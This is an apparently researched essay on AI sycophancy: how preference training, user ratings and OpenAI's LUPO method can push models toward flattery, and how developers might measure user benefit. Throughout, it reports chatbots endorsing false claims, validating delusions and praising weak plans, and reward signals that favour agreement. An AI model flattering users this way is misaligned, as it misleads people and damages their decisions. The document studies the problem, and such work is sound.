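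The rule treats every prompt separately, whereas real training adjusts a single network that answers them all. Training on ratings from thousands of users who liked praise for their poems can therefore affect the model's reply to someone who has stopped taking medication, even if nobody rated such a conversation. In this way, individual ratings can produce something like a disposition. This is also an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

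### When preference training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues extend this reasoning from two replies to all the replies a model might give. For a prompt in which the user states or implies something false, they divide the possible replies into those that endorse the claim and those that correct it. They then average exp(β × reward) within each group, weighting each reply by how often the starting model would give it. They prove that training increases agreement exactly when this average is higher for the endorsing group. When training is light, the condition simplifies to endorsing replies having a higher average reward than correcting ones.

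Light and heavy training can have opposite effects. Suppose every correction scores 0.5, while 95% of the endorsing replies score 0.3 and the remaining 5% are charming enough to score 1.0. Endorsing replies average 0.335, so light training reduces endorsement. But under heavy training, with β at 10, the few charming replies dominate the exponential average and agreement increases. A small trial run could therefore suggest that a reward signal discourages sycophancy when the full run would increase it.

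The starting model also affects the result, because training has little to amplify if the model almost never endorses a false claim. But with a lead of 0.10 and a β of 50, the probability of a flattering reply would still rise from 0.1% to about 13%.

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to the people who give the ratings. For every pair of one endorsing and one correcting reply, they take the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the endorsing one, then average the results. If the average is positive, and the reward model can fit people's choices exactly, endorsing replies receive the higher average reward. Under this measure, a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose people choose the endorsing reply 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is superb. Endorsement wins 54% of all votes, but the average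 of the logarithms is slightly negative, so correcting replies receive the higher average reward.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the endorsing replies had the higher average score. As the theory predicts, picking the highest-scoring reply from larger samples made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. Because the model was instructed to write each kind of reply, the replies may differ from those it would give without that instruction. On most prompts, the reward models scored the corrections higher on average,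 which is a better result than the usual account of preference training suggests.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false claim. The penalty is just large enough to return agreement to its level before training, and they prove that no other way of doing this stays closer to the ordinary result of training. In the business plan example with *w* at 0.5, the penalty would be 0.10, which cancels the flattering reply's lead and leaves its share at 10%. They did not test the correction, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman, who found that subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy.

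The penalty requires a detector that can recognise agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect one may teach the model to exploit the detector's errors. Someone must also decide which of the user's claims are false. That is feasible for trivia, but the reply that called a business idea genius endorsed a hope that was not exactly false. The penalty also only returns agreement to its earlier level, which does little good if the model was already sycophantic.

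### What models learn before anyone's preferences

Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three families of open models was present before the models were trained on preference data. The developers of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 had published versions of their models from successive stages of training, so the researchers could run the same three tests before and after that stage. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic replies after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training.

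| Model | Gives up correct answers | Sides with the user's opinion | Social sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion) | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Three of those four involved OLMo 3. In every comparison, the fine-tuned model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Even the base models sided with the user on opinion questions about 71–72% of the time. Social sycophancy rose most during fine-tuning, from 41–53% in the base models to 75–84%.

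Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies sycophantic answers and checked that strengthening it made the models more sycophantic, though only slightly in OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each dataset produced this pattern. Fine-tuning data and preference data produced it to a similar degree per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The four datasets that produced it most strongly all came from fine-tuning. They acknowledge that these measurements do not prove causation.

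They found that the largest rise in OLMo 3's tendency to side with users, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Users' preferences had no direct part in that stage, which complicates any account that rests on human approval.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their study. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already been through preference training. An open model that imitates their answers may inherit habits that people's ratings helped to create, so its score before preference training may already reflect human approval. In all three model families, the preferred replies in the preference data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, so the pressure that Shapira and colleagues describe was present, though it often had little effect.

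Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible for sycophancy than users' preferences are, in contrast to the common explanation that the people who rate replies are to blame. Even if the common explanation is right, developers still bear responsibility, because users do not decide how much weight their ratings get.

### Whose preferences, and about what

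The preferences themselves may be less biased towards flattery than people usually assume. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three public collections of human choices between replies. They had a language model grade how agreeable each reply was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the first collection, crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. The preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a five-country collection designed to capture differences in values.

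Some of that preference is reasonable, because people should prefer agreement when they are right. When users made valid factual claims, both the crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by more than 14 points. The results differed most when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that measured preferences depend on who is asked, which examples they see and what kind of judgement the task requires.

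That contrast fits an untested conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that ratings favour agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply. They reason that a rater who believes a mistake in the prompt will see a correction as the worse answer. ChatGPT's users rate replies to their own prompts, as Chatbot Arena's voters do. The collections differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test the conjecture, but it gives a reason to expect ChatGPT's clicks to resemble Chatbot Arena's votes more than Community Alignment's.

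A modest gap in the ratings can lead to a large change in behaviour, since training can turn a lead of 0.10 into a shift from 10% to 69%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the preference data, so they cannot say whether a gap of 8.6 points would have a small or large effect.

Shapira and colleagues regard their analysis as support for training on explicit rules or model oversight, but replacing human raters with an automated judge can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into instructions for a judge, then trained a small model on the judge's scores. The instructions for social harmony told the judge to reward avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they trained one version of the model under a judge that emphasised the value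 and another under a judge that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the value had raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 2.95 points, a gap that had grown steadily from 0.34 points at step 10. They had deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

The largest measured increase in inappropriate agreement came from a change outside training. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised it by an average of 7 points across 14 models. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model that OpenAI withdrew. The profiles were synthetic and the questions were written to invite agreement, so the figures don't show how often this happens to real users. They do support OpenAI's observation that ChatGPT's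 memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, since memory also puts facts about the user in front of the model.

### Local user preference optimization

OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' choices long before the April update. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported this in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, and Low (2025) reprinted their account in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. People involved in the training told the reporters that ChatGPT showed users head-to-head comparisons millions of times a day, and that OpenAI used a distillation of the results to train the model. OpenAI's internal name for the method was LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

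This helps explain why OpenAI's two posts seemed inconsistent about how new its use of ratings was. The thumbs signal may well have been new in April, but training on users' approval was not.

According to the Journal's sources, prerelease versions of GPT-4o that had learned heavily from user signals showed little improvement on internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning. But one that OpenAI placed anonymously on LM Arena, the public site formerly called Chatbot Arena, did far better than expected. One person who worked on the model described training a language model to share users' preferences, after which "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". If these accounts are accurate, the method raised approval without much gain in measured ability. This doesn't prove flattery, since people may reasonably prefer a model that writes more clearly or understands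 their questions better. The reporters also say that engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

The sources are anonymous and spoke after families had begun to sue OpenAI, so some had reason to distance themselves from the method. Altman's memo is firmer evidence that the company valued the method. In December 2025, seven months after the rollback, he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to stop these signals from becoming too powerful and balanced user feedback with expert review. The company also says that GPT-5 cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. This suggests a developer can keep learning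 from users and still reduce sycophancy, but it does not show how much of the reduction came from changing the weight given to user ratings.

### From open models to ChatGPT

The open-model studies don't directly address why the April version of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the version before it. Yang and colleagues asked where most of a model's sycophancy comes from. Preference training could contribute only a small part of that total and still account for most of the difference between two updates. The restored March version remained sycophantic after the rollback, according to Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved too much*, a Wall Street Journal article from February 2026. Yang and colleagues' results would lead one to expect this, though the use of LUPO in earlier updates would also explain it.

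The open models' preference training was also much milder than the training the Journal describes. Their developers used fixed datasets and trained directly on pairs of replies, without a separate reward model. ChatGPT users rated the current version, and their choices helped train the next one, whose replies they then rated. If each round slightly favours agreement, the effect can build up over successive updates. A single pass through a published dataset would not reveal this.

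The analysis by Shapira and colleagues is closer to OpenAI's procedure, but their formula can predict the size of the effect only from the weights, the scores and how strongly the model was optimised, none of which OpenAI has published. Their result does show that the company's explanation is plausible, because a modest bias in ratings, with enough weight on them and enough training, would be sufficient to produce the change that users saw. Yang and colleagues show that a model can be sycophantic without these conditions, so removing the ratings would not have made GPT-4o candid.

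OpenAI could separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the update's other changes. It would need to train the April update again with the weight on thumbs-up set to zero and everything else unchanged, then compare the two versions on the same sycophancy test. Outsiders cannot run this experiment because they don't have the model or the rating data.

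## Approval, engagement, satisfaction and benefit as measures of success

If OpenAI repeated the April training without the thumbs-up signal, it would learn only which version was more sycophantic. To decide which version was better for users, it would still need a success metric, the measurement a developer uses to judge which version of a model is better, and a reason to think that a higher score means users are better served. That assumption is a bridge claim, because it links a number the company can collect to a fact about people's lives that it can't observe.

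Approval and engagement are easy to record. Satisfaction, a user's considered judgment of the product after some time, requires a survey. Benefit is what is good for the user, whether or not the user approves of it. Nobody can record benefit directly, so a developer who cares about it has to choose a proxy.

### Six candidate metrics

The thumbs-up rate is the share of rated replies that users liked. Users rate a single reply within seconds, but many replies prove good or bad only when somebody acts on them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that a person who rates advice on the spot has to predict how following it will go, and that the advice itself shapes the prediction. A model can therefore raise its score by making people too optimistic. In one of their examples, a chatbot falsely tells a shopper who wants 8K resolution that two of the three available products have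 it, and the shopper can't check this before buying.

A side-by-side preference is just as quick to give, and people who are hard to please no longer lower the score, because everyone compares one reply with another. The result is only relative, so a reply can win when both are bad. Users who can't check the facts in either reply have little to judge by except tone, length and confidence. The method also misses habits that are pleasant at first but become tiresome over repeated conversations.

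The return rate is the share of users who come back within a day, a week or a month. It doesn't record users' judgements, so analysts have to infer them. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) does this openly, treating the return signal as an overall estimate of the user's satisfaction at the end of the session. But people also return out of habit, compulsion or lack of alternatives, as *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) warns. And someone whose problem the model has solved may have no reason to come back.

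User return is also hard to trace to any particular thing the product did. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes the signal as sparse, delayed and only partly attributable to any recommendation. Among people who had used a recommendation service on at most one day a week for two weeks, only about 4% went on to use it on three or more days in each of two later weeks. The researchers therefore looked for behaviour on a single day that predicted this change. Given one user who increased their use this much and one who did not, their model ranked the pair correctly about two times in three. A developer who optimises for such a predictor assumes both that the day's behaviour indicates later return and that return indicates the user was well served.

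Satisfaction is usually measured by asking people, some weeks later, what they think of the product. By then a user may have noticed that the praise was empty or the advice was poor. But the answers come only from people who kept using the product and replied, and each answer reduces many conversations to one impression. A user who never discovers that the model misled them will report being satisfied.

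A developer can instead ask users how a decision turned out. They might have to wait an evening to judge a restaurant or years to judge a business, but they then know facts they lacked when they read the reply. Exposing people to real consequences to collect training data is practically and ethically difficult, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences. A second model predicts what would probably happen after the user acts, and the evaluator rates the conversation after seeing that prediction. The second model doesn't see the conversation, so the chatbot can't raise its score by distorting the prediction.

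Measuring benefit requires someone to define a good outcome. In a simulated shopping task, Liang and colleagues define the user's true utility as 0 if they buy nothing and −1 if the product lacks the feature they required. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable one cost $400 scores 0.8. The formula works because the simulated shopper wants one feature and a low price. A similar formula for leaving a marriage would require a view about what marriage is for. People's judgments of real outcomes also depend partly on luck, since good advice can end badly. And people see only the path they took, so someone whom the model talked out of a plan cannot report how it would have turned out.

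Finally, experts can rate replies against written principles, as OpenAI's testers informally did with the Model Spec. Each rating takes minutes and reflects the judgement of the experts and of whoever wrote the principles. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) described a more formal version, in which the company and more than 90 physicians built scoring guides for complex conversations. Experts can spot an error that would please almost every user. But they read only a sample, they don't know the person who asked, and they don't live with the result. The principles may also leave out something that matters to the user.

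### Theories of what is good for a person

Whether any of these metrics measures benefit depends on what benefit is. Philosophers discuss this as a question about well-being, meaning what is ultimately good for a person rather than useful for getting something else. They usually sort the answers into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry.

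Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. If they are right, a thumbs-up is evidence of benefit to the extent that it records a moment of pleasure. But hedonists count pleasure over a whole life, and a compliment that pleases someone today may lead to bankruptcy months later. The thumbs-up rate would be a good hedonist measure only if pleasant replies went along with more pleasure overall. Asking users which of two replies they prefer resembles a test proposed by John Stuart Mill, who thought that the people to consult about which of two pleasures is better are "competent judges" who have experienced both. ChatGPT users who make this comparison have read both replies, but few have used both kinds of assistant for long.

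The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experience you liked, such as that of writing a great novel, while you lay plugged in and unaware of it. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. The case leads many people to a desire theory, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. On this theory, someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't get what she wants from the machine, because it only makes her think she has written one.

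Flattery does something similar on a small scale. A user who shares a weak manuscript and hears that it is brilliant gets the experience of having written a good book. Even under the simplest desire theory, which counts only the fulfilment of present desires, her thumbs-up does not prove that she benefited, because she wanted the book to be good. Immediate ratings are much better evidence when a user wants something from the reply itself, such as a shorter answer or a funnier limerick, because she knows at once whether she got it.

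Some desire theorists may add up all the desires a person satisfies over a lifetime. The return rate fits this view well and shares its main difficulty. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for it every morning, and causes quite severe suffering in anyone who misses a dose. The addict satisfies another strong desire each morning, so the total keeps rising and the daily return rate would be excellent, yet it is hard to see any reason to start taking the drug.

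One reply is to give priority to people's desires about the shape of their lives as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. Asking users weeks later whether they are satisfied comes closest to measuring this. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* argues that life-satisfaction theories, which are popular among social scientists, are a version of the same view. But a product survey measures what people think of ChatGPT, which may have little to do with how they think their lives are going. Their answers also depend on what they can compare it with. The encyclopedia describes an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to stay because he has no conception of life as a cook or gardener outside. Someone who has only ever used a flattering assistant may be content for the same reason.

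Informed desire theories deal with the monk by asking what a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. The natural metric here is the user's verdict on how a decision turned out, though the user has learned only one fact, what happened after their choice. The encyclopedia adds that, on this theory, giving people something they would want if informed, but do not in fact want, does not benefit them. This condition matters to any developer tempted to decide on users' behalf.

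John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Anyone who thinks her life is going badly must believe that some things are good for people regardless of what they want. Objective-list theorists hold this view, and their lists might include knowledge, friendship and running one's own life. Expert ratings suit this view if the principles name the right goods and a reader can find those goods in a transcript. The Model Spec is a set of rules for an assistant rather than a list of goods, so a developer would have to show that obeying the rules tends to bring about the goods.

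No theory of well-being settles which metric to use. A hedonist might trust experts more than clicks if experts were better at predicting what people will enjoy next year. An objective-list theorist who puts autonomy on the list might give users' own choices great weight. Nor does a theory of well-being determine how far a company should promote well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can hold a highly élitist view of the good life and still oppose all paternalistic interference. A developer could therefore think its users are mistaken about their own good and still give them what they ask for.

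### Revealed and considered preferences

Economists favoured desire theories of well-being partly because choices can be observed, whereas pleasure is private and hard to measure. They came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of the preferences that people's choices reveal. Product teams that treat clicks as evidence of what users want rely on the same idea.

Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which economists usually assume are identical. Revealed preferences are the tastes that would explain what a person does. Normative preferences represent the person's actual interests, and one guide to them is considered preferences, which people hold after reflection. A child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla reveals a preference that everyone should respect. A worker who puts all her retirement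 savings into her employer's stock may be confused about the risk, since surveys find that workers on average think such stock is less risky than a diversified fund.

"How Are Preferences Revealed?" lists five conditions that make a gap between people's choices and their actual interests more likely: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. Passive choice can have large effects. At four companies that changed their retirement plans, 25 to 43% of new employees had enrolled after six months when they had to sign up, compared with 86 to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default, so the number of people using it was weak evidence of how many would have picked it.

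A thumbs-up is much better evidence about a coding reply than about career advice. Someone who asks ChatGPT for code can run it and learn within a minute whether the answer was good. People ask whether to resign only a few times in a lifetime, and they never find out how the other choice would have gone.

The clearest difficulty is timing. Beshears and colleagues give an investment example whose numbers can also be applied to criticism. Suppose that hearing frank comments on a draft on Monday hurts the writer by 4 units that day and helps her by 6 units on Tuesday, and that she gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. On Sunday she halves both amounts and gets −2 + 3 = +1, so she wants the criticism. On Monday the hurt counts in full, so she gets −4 + 3 = −1 and would rather have praise. She might tell ChatGPT on Sunday to be blunt, then give it a thumbs-down on Monday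 for being blunt.

Both are real choices by the same person, and OpenAI could log both. Beshears and colleagues conclude that revealed preferences can't be a reliable guide in such cases, and that economists need further assumptions about which choice represents her interests. They suggest six methods for identifying that choice, including studying what people choose after long experience and asking them directly. None is ideal, and Beshears and colleagues recommend using the methods together.

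### When engagement rises and users lose

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) consider a platform that wants to make its users happy but can see only what they do. They begin with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right.

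In their model, a user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos. The user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective side, and doing something else instead is worth *W*. After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But after each item there is also a probability *p* that the impulsive side wants one more, and then the user carries on without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the moreishness of the content. Two formulas follow:

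- average session length: 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- average net value to the reflective side: (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula comes from the items the user wanted, and the second from the items consumed after the user had had enough. Overstaying makes the session longer and leaves the user worse off. The user's reflective side decides whether to visit at all, so the user stays away if the expected value of a visit falls below zero.

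Suppose an item is worth 3, other activities are worth 1, and *q* is 0.5. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Average session length | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 items | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 items | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 items | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 items | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (the user has quit) | 0 |

A platform that tests each change and keeps whatever lengthens sessions will raise *p* to 0.8, where the user gains nothing from visiting. Any further increase makes the user quit "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds for any starting values in which the content is worth more than the alternative. If the platform had instead left *p* at zero and raised *q* to 0.8, by offering content that holds people's interest longer, sessions would also have averaged 5 items, but their value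 would have been 10. The platform therefore can't tell from session length whether the visit was worth 1 or 10.

Kleinberg and colleagues' more general result allows every property of the content to vary at once. Whenever the most engaging content is worse for users than some alternative, either it is more moreish or it holds their interest for longer while giving less value per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that takes ten exchanges to fix a bug it could have fixed in two would have the same fault.

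Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best available result when none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. When more moreish content is also more valuable, engagement and value rise together at first, then diverge. Their analysis also depends on treating the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones, a choice they state openly. A hedonist could object that the model leaves out the enjoyment of eating the chips.

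In the model, the reflective side decides whether to visit, so OpenAI's return rate is better evidence of benefit than the length of a visit. But a return shows only that the user expects some gain. In the table, people come back as readily when a visit is worth 1 as when it is worth 4. Flattery can also distort a user's estimate of what a visit is worth. Someone who believes that ChatGPT has recognised their genius may decide, after calm reflection, to come back tomorrow. This is a possible explanation of how HH could raise the daily return rate without being more useful, but the model is about feeds, and no one has fitted it to a chatbot.

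Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they want to spend and comparing that with how much they do spend. Because surveys yield far less data than logs, they propose using surveys mainly to learn when engagement is trustworthy. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), another theoretical analysis, finds that a platform that can't measure value can still serve users much better, while losing little engagement, by showing items that a few people might love alongside the popular ones. A chatbot that gives one reply at a time has less room to do this.

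### Two versions and five metrics

Suppose a developer gives a warm version of a model to 1,000 people who want an opinion on a business plan, and a candid version to another 1,000. The figures in this table are invented.

| Metric | When measured | Warm version | Candid version | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up share of rated replies | Within a minute | 90% | 75% | Warm |
| Replies that experts say meet the written principles | Within a day | 65% | 90% | Candid |
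| Users who return | The following week | 62% | 58% | Warm |
| Average satisfaction out of 10 | After six weeks | 7.8 | 7.3 | Warm |
| Launched businesses whose owners say it went well | After two years | 30% | 50% | Candid |

Measuring later does not steadily favour one version. The warm version's users are happier at six weeks because their businesses have not had time to fail, while some of the candid version's users are still upset about plans they dropped. The warm version wins three rows to two, but the developer chose which rows to include. Adding side-by-side preference would probably make it four to two, and adding ratings from two more expert panels would make it four to four.

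The last row looks closest to benefit, but the result depends on how the developer counts. Suppose 600 people launched a business after talking to the warm version, and 180 of them did well. For the candid version, 300 launched and 150 did well. The candid version has the higher success rate, 50% against 30%, but the warm version has 30 more successes. It also has 270 more failures, so it is better overall only if one success does more than nine times as much good as one failure does harm.

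To choose a metric, the developer would need to research why people came back, whether those who answered the survey resemble those who didn't, and how well the experts' ratings predict later outcomes. It could even try to estimate how many of the people who gave up their plans would have succeeded.

Measuring benefit would also require decisions that more data would not settle. One is how many failed businesses a successful one is worth, and the answer might differ between a user with rich parents and one who has invested her only savings. Others are whose judgment counts when a user is pleased after six weeks and sorry after two years, and whether an expert may overrule a user who is pleased both times.

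### "Long-term user satisfaction" and "healthy engagement"

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This still relies on users' judgment, but no longer mainly on their reactions in the seconds after a reply, which is a real improvement if users tend to see through flattery with time. OpenAI did not say how long the long term is, which matters because the warm version in the invented table wins at six weeks and loses at two years. The phrase also leaves open what users should be satisfied with, how to count those who have left, and what to do about people who are satisfied because the model has misled them.

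By August, OpenAI was describing its aim differently, writing that it was improving how it measured "real-world usefulness over the long term" and that it cared more about whether users leave having done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. Both aims are closer to the outcome of a decision than to how a user feels about the product. They suit a user who wants to understand a lab result, but not one who wants approval of a harmful plan.

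The same post contains an example that doesn't fit either. OpenAI says that if a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer but should help the user think it through. The user came for an answer, but OpenAI had decided it was better for the user to work the question out. That is a judgement about the value of autonomy, and measuring whether users got what they came for would not have produced it.

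Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement." The phrase implies that not all use counts as success, but it leaves healthy use undefined. Engagement data can't supply the definition, since one session may be worth ten times as much to the user as another of the same length. OpenAI justifies watching return rates by arguing that if ChatGPT genuinely helps people, they will want more of it and will subscribe. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that people who return have been helped, because habit or flattery could also bring them back.

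OpenAI could learn more from the break reminders it began showing during long sessions in August. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people who often leave straight after a break were probably staying on impulse. The pop-up in OpenAI's illustration offers two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither of which lets users report that they regret the session. The number of users who stop when they see the reminder would still be informative, but OpenAI's post doesn't say whether the company uses the reminders to learn this.

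The August post ends with a test unrelated to usage: whether OpenAI's staff would feel reassured if someone they love turned to ChatGPT for support. The philosopher Stephen Darwall similarly suggests that what contributes to a person's well-being is whatever one ought to want for her sake insofar as one cares for her. But OpenAI's test depends on what its staff would feel, not what they ought to want, and it produces no score for ranking two versions of a model.

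In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned employees that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Someone who opens ChatGPT every day counts towards that goal whether or not their use is healthy.

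## What studies find when approval and interests are measured separately

To find out whether the responses users approve of also benefit them, researchers have to measure approval and benefit in the same conversations or the same people. OpenAI's two posts about the rollback report no such measurement for the April update, but several studies of similar chatbots do something close to it. These studies measure approval in different ways, from real thumbs ratings to a choice between chatbots, and their definitions of harm vary even more.

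### Thumbs-up ratings for risky conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings much as OpenAI does. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues compared those ratings with a separate judgement of whether each conversation put the user at risk.

The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. It is seldom clear from a transcript what somebody values, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. They compare this potential to a doctor's power to mislead a patient, which comes from both controlling access to drugs and explaining the illness, and exists even if the doctor never uses it.

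A small language model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on three scales from none to severe. A conversation rates as moderate for distorted beliefs if the chatbot validates questionable beliefs, and as severe if it confirms a delusion or makes things up. It rates as moderate for value judgements if the user regularly asks for verdicts, such as whether they are a good person. The scale for actions covers users who keep asking what to do about significant decisions.

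More than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is weaker agreement than it sounds because the scales have only four levels. A one-level error can turn a mild rating into a moderate one, and the comparison with thumbs ratings depends on the boundary between those two levels.

Sharma and colleagues applied the scales to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. On all three scales, the conversations that Opus marked as moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations as a whole. The researchers found consistent patterns across subject areas, which suggests that the difference doesn't arise only because people who ask for code give a thumbs-down when it doesn't run, lowering the overall average.

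The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. The share of thumbs-up ratings was again above average when a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user appeared to have acted against their own values or taken on a judgement that wasn't theirs. Some users had sent messages Claude had drafted, often to a partner or an ex, and came back to write things like "I regretted it instantly".

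The contrast makes sense, because users can only mark down a harm they have noticed. Someone who sends a message that sounds nothing like them may realise it within the hour, but someone who now believes that colleagues are stalking them thinks the chatbot told the truth. Part of the contrast, however, comes from how the researchers identified these cases. They counted regret as a sign of a misguided action, and a user who has just expressed regret is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. They counted thanks such as "you've opened my eyes" as a sign of an adopted belief, and a grateful user is likely to give one.

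A rating doesn't show how the same person would have rated a different reply. A man who tells Claude about his divorce may give a thumbs-up for the attention, and he might have given one to a reply that was slower to call his wife a narcissist. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that each rating covers a whole conversation. They are on firmer ground with the weaker claim that the ratings lack the signs of dislike that ought to appear if people had noticed and disliked this side of the conversations.

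Ratings matter most when a developer trains on them, so the researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude generate 3,600 conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering reply, and sampled 32 replies to each. They then picked the reply that the reward model scored highest from a growing number of candidates. The share of disempowering replies hardly changed as the number of candidates grew, whereas it would have risen if the reward model had favoured them.

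This result is milder than the thumbs ratings would suggest. It is also rough, because the program that graded the replies sometimes treated two differently when they gave identical advice and only one added something like "but you know best". Still, a developer whose users prefer such replies can apparently end up with a reward model that doesn't favor them, though this one didn't penalize them either.

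### Advice after a quarrel

An experiment can answer a question that ratings from ordinary use can't, because the researchers decide who gets which reply. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported three preregistered experiments, meaning they had filed their analysis plans in advance. Myra Cheng, the lead author, also led the work on the ELEPHANT benchmark.

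The experiments had 2,405 participants, all in the United States. In two of the experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum that ELEPHANT also used. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Some participants read a reply that sided with the poster, and others read one rewritten to agree with the forum. In the live experiment, 800 people described a real quarrel of their own to a chatbot and talked about it for eight turns. The table gives the estimated difference between the sycophantic and the non-sycophantic reply, in points on seven-point scales.

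| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own quarrel, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

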